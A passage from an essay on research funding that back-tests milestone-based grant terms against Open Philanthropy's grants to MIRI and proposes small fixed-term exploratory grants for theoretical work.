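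A stop in funding would not have closed MIRI immediately. At the 2016 review, it had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. It also had other donors, who might have replaced the money or might have left because of Open Philanthropy's decision.

This back-test relies heavily on hindsight. "Combine the two algorithms" looks like a natural milestone because somebody did it. In 2015 MIRI had chosen "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", and a judge would have had to record no result for that. Knowing the grant amounts also makes it easy to pick a cap that binds in 2019; a cap of $10 million would not have bound until 2020. MIRI might also have behaved differently under such terms. It could have published more, chosen safer questions or refused the money. The back-test can show that the terms were possible to write and would have forced a decision, but one case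 can't show that they would have led to better decisions.

### Do fixed terms suit only problems that are half understood?

A team can state conditions for proof and refutation only once it knows roughly what it is looking for. The most valuable theoretical work may come earlier, when people are confused and still trying to find the question. If every theory grant required a problem statement, funders would not support that search, and researchers would learn to invent precise questions they did not care about. The problem gets worse if AI takes over the precise questions, because people will then be needed mainly for the vague ones.

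The best reply is to set aside a small part of the budget for grants with a fixed end date and no milestones. A funder that spends £2 million a year on theory might use £300,000 of it to pay a few people to think. They would owe the funder only a short public account of what they tried. The money would stop on the agreed date whatever they had found, and anyone who wanted more would have to propose a question precise enough for the terms above. The funder could lose the whole allocation, but it would know the maximum loss at the start.

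This makes choosing the people the hard part, since the funder has no project to assess. The funder also has to choose a length, because the same £300,000 could pay three people for one year or one person for three. A single year costs less per person but encourages safe topics. MIRI needed about three years of full-time research to pose the open problem that led to logical induction. A one-year allocation would have ended long before the researchers had a question that a funder could write into a grant.
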